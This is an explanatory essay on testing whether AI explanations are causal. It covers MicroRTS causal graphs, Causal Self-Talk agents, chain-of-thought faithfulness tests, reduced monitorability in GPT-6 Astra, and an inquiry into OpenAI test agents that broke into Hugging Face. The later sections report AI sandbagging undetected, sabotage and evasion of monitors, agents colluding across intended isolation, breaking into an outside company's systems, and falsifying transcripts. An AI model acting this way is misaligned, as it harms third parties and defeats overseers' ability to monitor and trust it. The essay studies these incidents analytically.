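The experts gave the local models average ratings between 4.0 and 4.75 out of 5 for explanation quality and trust. One expert thought two arrows contradicted each other: more blue Heavy units led to fewer Ranged ones, and more Ranged units led to fewer Heavy ones. The expert accepted them as a trade-off after the experimenter explained them. People are good at finding a plausible explanation for a graph, so it would have been useful to show some experts a graph with a few false arrows and see whether they trusted it less.

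### A cause missing from the comparison

CausalXRL learns from undisturbed play, whereas the robot study in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* perturbed the actions at random. The arrows in CausalXRL's graph are causal only if the recorded variables include every common cause of the two variables an arrow connects. Zhang and colleagues assume this because they consider all relevant state variables to be in the data. They also add elapsed time to remove correlations between things that happen at the same stage of a game.

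But the policy takes all 6,912 numbers as input, and the counts omit positions, health and most of the rest. If the agent builds Ranged units when an enemy approaches, the enemy's position affects both what it builds and the losses that follow, and the program can't adjust for that position.

One of the missing variables is itself a count. To estimate the effect of blue Ranged units on the change in red Heavy units, the published algorithm adjusts for every other count except the current number of red Heavy units. Suppose that blue tends to have a Ranged unit when red has a Heavy one, and that a Heavy unit has a 10 per cent chance of dying at each step, whatever blue has. If red has one Heavy unit in 80 per cent of the moments when blue has a Ranged one and in 20 per cent of the others, and otherwise has none, the average change in the number of red Heavy units is −0.08 with a Ranged unit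 and −0.02 without. The program would estimate an effect of −0.06 where there is none, and more data would only narrow the margin of error around that false estimate. In the real game, Ranged units do kill Heavy ones, so the arrow is probably right, but the program might have drawn it even if they didn't.

Storing an entry only when a count changes can also create false arrows. Suppose blue gains a worker in 10 per cent of steps, with or without barracks, and with barracks it also independently gains a soldier in 10 per cent of steps. Without barracks, every stored entry records a new worker. With barracks, something changes in 19 per cent of steps, and only 53 per cent of the stored entries include a new worker. Barracks therefore seem to cut worker production almost in half, although they have no effect on it.

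Zhang and colleagues checked how the global graph depends on the 95 per cent rule. The 95 per cent interval removed five arrows that a 90 per cent interval kept, and a 99 per cent interval removed three more. They treat the surviving arrows as stronger evidence, which is reasonable with respect to sampling error, but a stricter interval does not remove a confounder. Two of the arrows removed at 95 per cent, from blue bases to blue workers and from red barracks to red Heavy units, were certainly real, because the rules provide no other way to produce those units. The first probably disappeared because of a lack of overlap, since a player who has lost every base has usually almost lost the game. The two arrows that had puzzled the expert disappeared at 99 per cent.

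### Adding a unit to the board

Some arrows in the graph don't describe the agent. The one from red barracks to red Heavy units describes the opponent, COAC, a program that won a MicroRTS competition in 2020, and others follow from the game's rules. Zhang and colleagues say their graphs are meant to match the policy's behaviour in the recorded games, not to recover the network's internal computations. That limit is reasonable, but it means a graph of unit counts can be accurate even if the network doesn't use the number of units.

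They tested one arrow by intervention. The local model implied that more blue Heavy units would reduce the number of red ones, so they simulated producing more, and a blue Heavy unit destroyed a red one. This is a single example, and the rules already make that result likely because Heavy units can attack.

A better test would use the arrow from blue Heavy units to fewer blue Ranged units, because it seems to describe a choice the agent makes. The interface already lets users edit the board, so an analyst could take several hundred saved states, add a Heavy unit to a random half of them, let the agent play on from every state and count the Ranged units it builds. The added unit would cost the agent nothing, whereas in normal play Heavy and Ranged units cost 2 resources each. If the agent builds as many Ranged units in the edited states as in the unedited ones, the arrow probably reflected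 a shortage of resources and not a preference for a certain mix of units.

If the agent builds fewer Ranged units after a Heavy unit is added, the added unit may have changed the course of the battle, or the network may have responded to the unit in its observation. To distinguish these explanations, the analyst could add the Heavy unit to the observation for a single step, but not to the game, and check whether the network becomes less likely to order a Ranged unit. To test whether unit counts are the right variables, the analyst could move the existing units without changing their number. If this changes what the agent builds as much as adding a unit does, the network uses something that the unit counts leave out.

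## Agents that state their reasons: testing whether the words cause the actions

The explanations of the StarCraft II agent came from a graph outside the agent, so they could make sense without being the agent's reasons. An agent that states its own reasons can have the same problem, because a network can learn to produce sentences about its behaviour that are unrelated to how it chooses its actions.

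### Notes to an earlier self

*Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz, 2022) describes agents at DeepMind that learned to act on their own explanations. The agents live in a simulated 3D building with a middle room and four outer rooms, each containing a duck. Every duck has a made-up tag (dax, gavagai, kleeg or plork), which the agent can read only by entering the room and looking at the duck. At the start of each trial, the agent stands in the middle room and gets an instruction such as "Collect a gavagai". Touching any duck ends the trial, but only the right one brings a reward. The tags usually stay in place between trials, but one time in ten the program shuffles them. A good agent therefore remembers where each tag is and notices when its memory is out of date.

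A simple way to make such an agent explain itself is to add a decoder, a small network that translates the agent's memory $m_t$ into a message $z_t$ about which tag is in which room. It learns from the tags' true locations. Like any probe, a decoder reports what the memory contains whether or not the policy uses it. Roy and colleagues therefore also tried feeding the message back into the agent, together with the next observation $x_{t+1}$:

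$$m_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}, z_t, m_t)$$

The message could now influence the agent, but the agent has no incentive to use it, since everything in $z_t$ came from $m_t$.

Causal Self-Talk gives the agent a reason. During training, the program sometimes replaces the memory with one from earlier in the same episode, but keeps the current message:

$$\tilde m_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}, z_t, m_{t'}) \qquad t' < t$$

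The agent then has no memory of recent events, but it can still read what it wrote. The experiments always reset its memory to the start of the episode, so what it wrote had to contain everything that mattered.

Roy and colleagues tried three ways of teaching the agent to use the note:

- In CST-RL, the agent really loses its memory while it plays, with a probability of 3 per cent at each step, and learns by reinforcement learning to earn as much reward as it can from there.
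- In CST-PD, the network learns from recorded episodes to choose the same actions with the note as it would have chosen with its full memory.
- In CST-MR, it learns, also from recordings, to reconstruct the lost memory itself.

### Following the message

The researchers measured faithfulness in two ways. For correlational faithfulness, they left the agent alone and checked whether it went to the room that its message gave as the location of the duck it was looking for. For causal faithfulness, they inserted a message at the start of a trial that gave a random room as the duck's location, and recorded whether the agent went there next. With four outer rooms, an agent that ignores the message will go to that room about a quarter of the time.

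All the agents earned similar rewards, and self-talk did about as well as the decoders on the correlational measure, but the methods differed in causal faithfulness. The ordinary decoder cannot influence the agent, and feeding its message back to the agent raised causal faithfulness only slightly above chance. All three kinds of self-talk raised it substantially, averaged over five to ten training runs per method. The results were weaker when the messages were sentences about a single tag rather than a list of all four. CST-RL still worked best and CST-PD worked moderately well, but CST-MR either disrupted learning or had little effect.

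An agent with a decoder and an agent with self-talk could look the same in a recording, since both could go to the duck's location given in their messages. The decoder's messages match the behaviour only while the policy happens to rely on the same information. If conditions change and the policy stops relying on that information, the decoder keeps producing messages as before. With self-talk, an analyst can change the message at that moment and see whether the agent follows it.

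However, to insert a message in this causal test, the researchers also had to reset the agent's memory to the start of the episode, which left it little besides the message to act on. In ordinary play, the agent has both the message and an intact memory, and the test doesn't show which one it follows. A stricter test would keep the memory intact, insert a message that contradicts it and count how often the agent follows the message. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that their interventions depend on the reset, and suggest training with less drastic memory losses so that an agent learns to combine an inserted message with what it remembers.

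They also point out that CST-RL rewards messages for being useful, which is nearly the same as being accurate in this task but may not be in others. The messages also describe only where the tags are. A full answer to "Why did you do that?" would include the agent's goals and plans, which would require training data for those too.

### Reasoning that the model reads back

Before answering, a language model trained by reinforcement learning writes a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that can run to many pages. Each word it writes becomes part of its next observation. Training often rewards only the final answer.

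This puts the model in much the same position as the agent with the fed-back decoder. The reasoning can influence the answer, but the model still has the question as input and may get the answer directly from it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful when the information that determines the answer passes through the written reasoning rather than around it. The paper reports that training models with this aim is a promising way to make their reasoning more faithful. Causal Self-Talk is based on the same idea.

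### Planting a hint

A common test is to influence the model and see whether its reasoning mentions the influence. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C when given the hint, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation would mention the hint.

The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Lie to Me* (2026) summarises them as showing rates of faithful reasoning as low as 25 per cent for Anthropic's model Claude and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Further reinforcement learning that rewarded only outcomes improved faithfulness modestly before the gains levelled off. This is unsurprising, because such a reward is the same whether or not the reasoning mentions the hint.

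These rates are low, but models that do not reason at length before answering seem to do worse. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) tested three reasoning models on exam questions from the large MMLU collection. The reasoning models described the cues that had influenced them much more reliably than any of the other models tested, including GPT-4o. Chua and Evans also found some evidence that training with reward models, networks that score how good a response looks, makes responses less faithful. They caution that their tasks were artificial and covered only one aspect of faithfulness.

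A model can score below 100 per cent without concealing anything. Suppose it picks C in 20 per cent of runs without the hint and in 60 per cent with it. If the hint never pushes the model away from C, a third of the C answers given with the hint would have been C anyway. A model that mentioned the hint exactly when it changed the answer would then score 67 per cent. To correct for this, researchers have to run each question many times with and without the hint.

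A similar problem affects a result that *Lie to Me* attributes to Cornish and Rogers. On 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time, but helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. The model may acknowledge only influences that look bad. The gap could also arise because a misleading hint conflicts with the model's own working, so its reasoning has to address the hint, whereas a correct hint may agree with an answer the model would have reached anyway. Comparing each puzzle with and without its hint would show how often the helpful hints changed the answer.

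Hint tests cover only the influences that researchers think to plant. They also measure whether the reasoning mentions a cause of the answer, not whether the reasoning itself causes the answer. A model that mentioned every hint, including those it ignored, would get a perfect score. A model may also acknowledge a hint's influence in its reasoning but not in its final answer, so the user may never learn of it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this divergence between reasoning and answer.

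### Resampling from one sentence onward

To find out whether a particular sentence affects the answer, researchers can go back to the point just before it and let the model continue again, many times. *Thought Branches* (2025) defines the importance of sentence $S_i$ as

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

$A_{S_i}$ is the final answer when the sentence stays in place, $A'_{S_i}$ is the answer after resampling, and $T_i$ is the new sentence the model writes at that point. The comparison uses only continuations in which $T_i$ differs in meaning from the original sentence. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in the table tennis study.

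Here is an invented example. A car drives to a town at 30 km/h and returns by the same road at 60 km/h, and the question is its average speed. The right answer is 40, because the car spends twice as long on the slow leg, but 45 is tempting. At one point the model writes, "I need the total time, not the average of the two speeds." With this sentence in place, 80 of 100 continuations end in 40 and 20 in 45. The researcher then resamples from just before the sentence and finds 50 continuations that start with a different idea. Of these, 15 end in 40 and 35 in 45. The importance of the sentence is

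$$0.3\,\ln\frac{0.3}{0.8} + 0.7\,\ln\frac{0.7}{0.2} \approx 0.58$$

With this many runs, sampling noise alone would produce a value of about 0.015 on average, so the sentence clearly matters.

This is a randomised experiment. The text before the sentence is the same in every run, and in a standard language model that text determines all the internal activations. Which sentence comes next depends only on a random draw, so no confounder can link the sentence to the answer.

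It would be quicker to replace the sentence by hand. Suppose the researcher writes, "The two legs take equally long, so I can average the speeds." The model has just read that the legs are the same distance, and would be very unlikely to write this itself. In many runs it corrects the mistake, and 75 per cent of the answers are still 40.

| What follows the same opening | Answer 40 | Answer 45 | Importance |
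|---|---|---|---|
| The original sentence | 80% | 20% | – |
| The researcher's sentence | 75% | 25% | 0.01 |
| A different idea of the model's own | 30% | 70% | 0.58 |
| The same, with the original idea kept out for good | 10% | 90% | 1.15 |

The hand-written replacement made the original sentence look unimportant because it tested how well the model detects a planted error, not what happens when the model doesn't come up with the right idea. Blurring the ball in Atari games has the same problem. In other cases, an odd replacement might disrupt the model's reasoning and make an unimportant sentence look important. Resampling avoids both errors because it uses only replacements the model could plausibly have written at that point.

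The last row of the table deals with a weakness of simple resampling. *Thought Branches* reports that models often regenerate an idea after an edit, so a removed sentence may reappear later. In the example, some of the continuations that start differently still mention the total time later. The paper defines an idea's resilience as the number of interventions needed to keep it out, and adds a second measure of importance for the case in which the idea never appears in the reasoning. This second measure takes more computation, and if the model nearly always produces the same idea, there may be hardly any natural text without it, in which case the data lack overlap.

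*Thought Anchors* (2025) used resampling to measure how much different kinds of sentences influence a model's answer. In two smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1, sentences that make a plan or deal with uncertainty ("Wait, let me check that") had more influence than those that do a calculation or recall a fact. The paper concludes that these high-level sentences give the reasoning its structure. That may be right, but a calculation can have little measured influence and still be necessary. If a model skips a multiplication it needs, it will probably do it two sentences later and get the same result, so resampling the original sentence has little effect on the answer.

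Resampling shows which of the written words affect the agent's actions, but it cannot reveal a reason that the model left out. Hint tests can reveal an omitted reason, but only one that the researcher planted.

### Less to read in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning

Companies use written reasoning mainly to catch misbehaviour. This depends on monitorability, which is how well someone reading the reasoning can tell that the model is doing something wrong. *Lie to Me* notes that a model's reasoning can be faithful by the standard of the hint tests and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out key factors.

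OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The more detailed system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models.

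The findings about evasion come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, so they show what the model can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. But in OpenAI's standard evaluations, too, Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour, according to the system card passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

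OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The logic is the same as in Causal Self-Talk, where an agent with an empty memory has to use its note. A model with a problem too long to solve in one step has to write down its intermediate results, where a monitor can read them. If this is right, the protection will shrink as models learn to do more without writing anything down. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond reading the reasoning.

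### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

Seven weeks before Astra's release, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt tried to work out why in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning and often ran to millions of tokens (words or fragments of words).

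Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, and were less interested in stealing solutions. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They had found another way to get the answers, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had not earned. As far as the researchers know, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers. Knowing how the test really worked would not be enough to explain the attack, because the explanation depends on what the agents wrongly believed.

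The main evidence about motives comes from the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. AI analysis agents labelled every motive that each of them expressed:

| Motive expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
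| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two motives are almost equally common, so these counts do little to show which mattered more. The evidence for that comes from a second set of labels, in which the main motive was the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. Wijk and colleagues say that the two were often hard to tell apart, and that they had no time to check the labels carefully. But they give a good argument for their reading, which is that many agents were already very confident that their task had no legitimate solution, and so had little use for one.

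The reasons the 100 agents gave are not independent evidence, because the agents had read the same messages and some may have repeated a reason they found there. The agents also often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. In one case, however, an agent asked the others whether it should email an outside researcher and appears to have dropped the idea because another agent objected.

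The records have weaknesses too. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, although the cases investigators found were obvious tests. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that some of the analysis agents were deceptive.

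OpenAI's own report adds behavioural evidence. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the hardest 22 per cent of tasks made up 93 per cent of those the agents discussed with one another, so a hard task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as an easier one. OpenAI interprets this as a sign that the agents were highly motivated to solve the hard tasks. But an agent with an easy task may have finished before it saw the messages, so the time available is a possible confounder.

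Wijk and colleagues do not report any rerun to test their explanation. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that the researchers could not query. OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident and closed it to research. Their explanation is therefore based on what the agents wrote and did during a single incident.

An analyst with access to the model could test the agents' motives in a sealed simulation with no real company to attack. The analyst would take several hundred transcripts, cut each one off just before the agent decides to join, and let the agent continue many times. In a random half of the runs, the agent would first read a credible notice that the scorer checks only the answer. If the agents wanted information about the scorer, far fewer of them should join after reading the notice. If they wanted solutions,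 or were following the crowd, it should make little difference. Adding a notice would be less artificial than editing a sentence of the agent's reasoning by hand, because it changes what the agent reads rather than what it has supposedly thought. The analyst could run the same test today on the 5 per cent of agents that used GPT-5.6 Sol, but their motives may have differed from those of the other 95 per cent.
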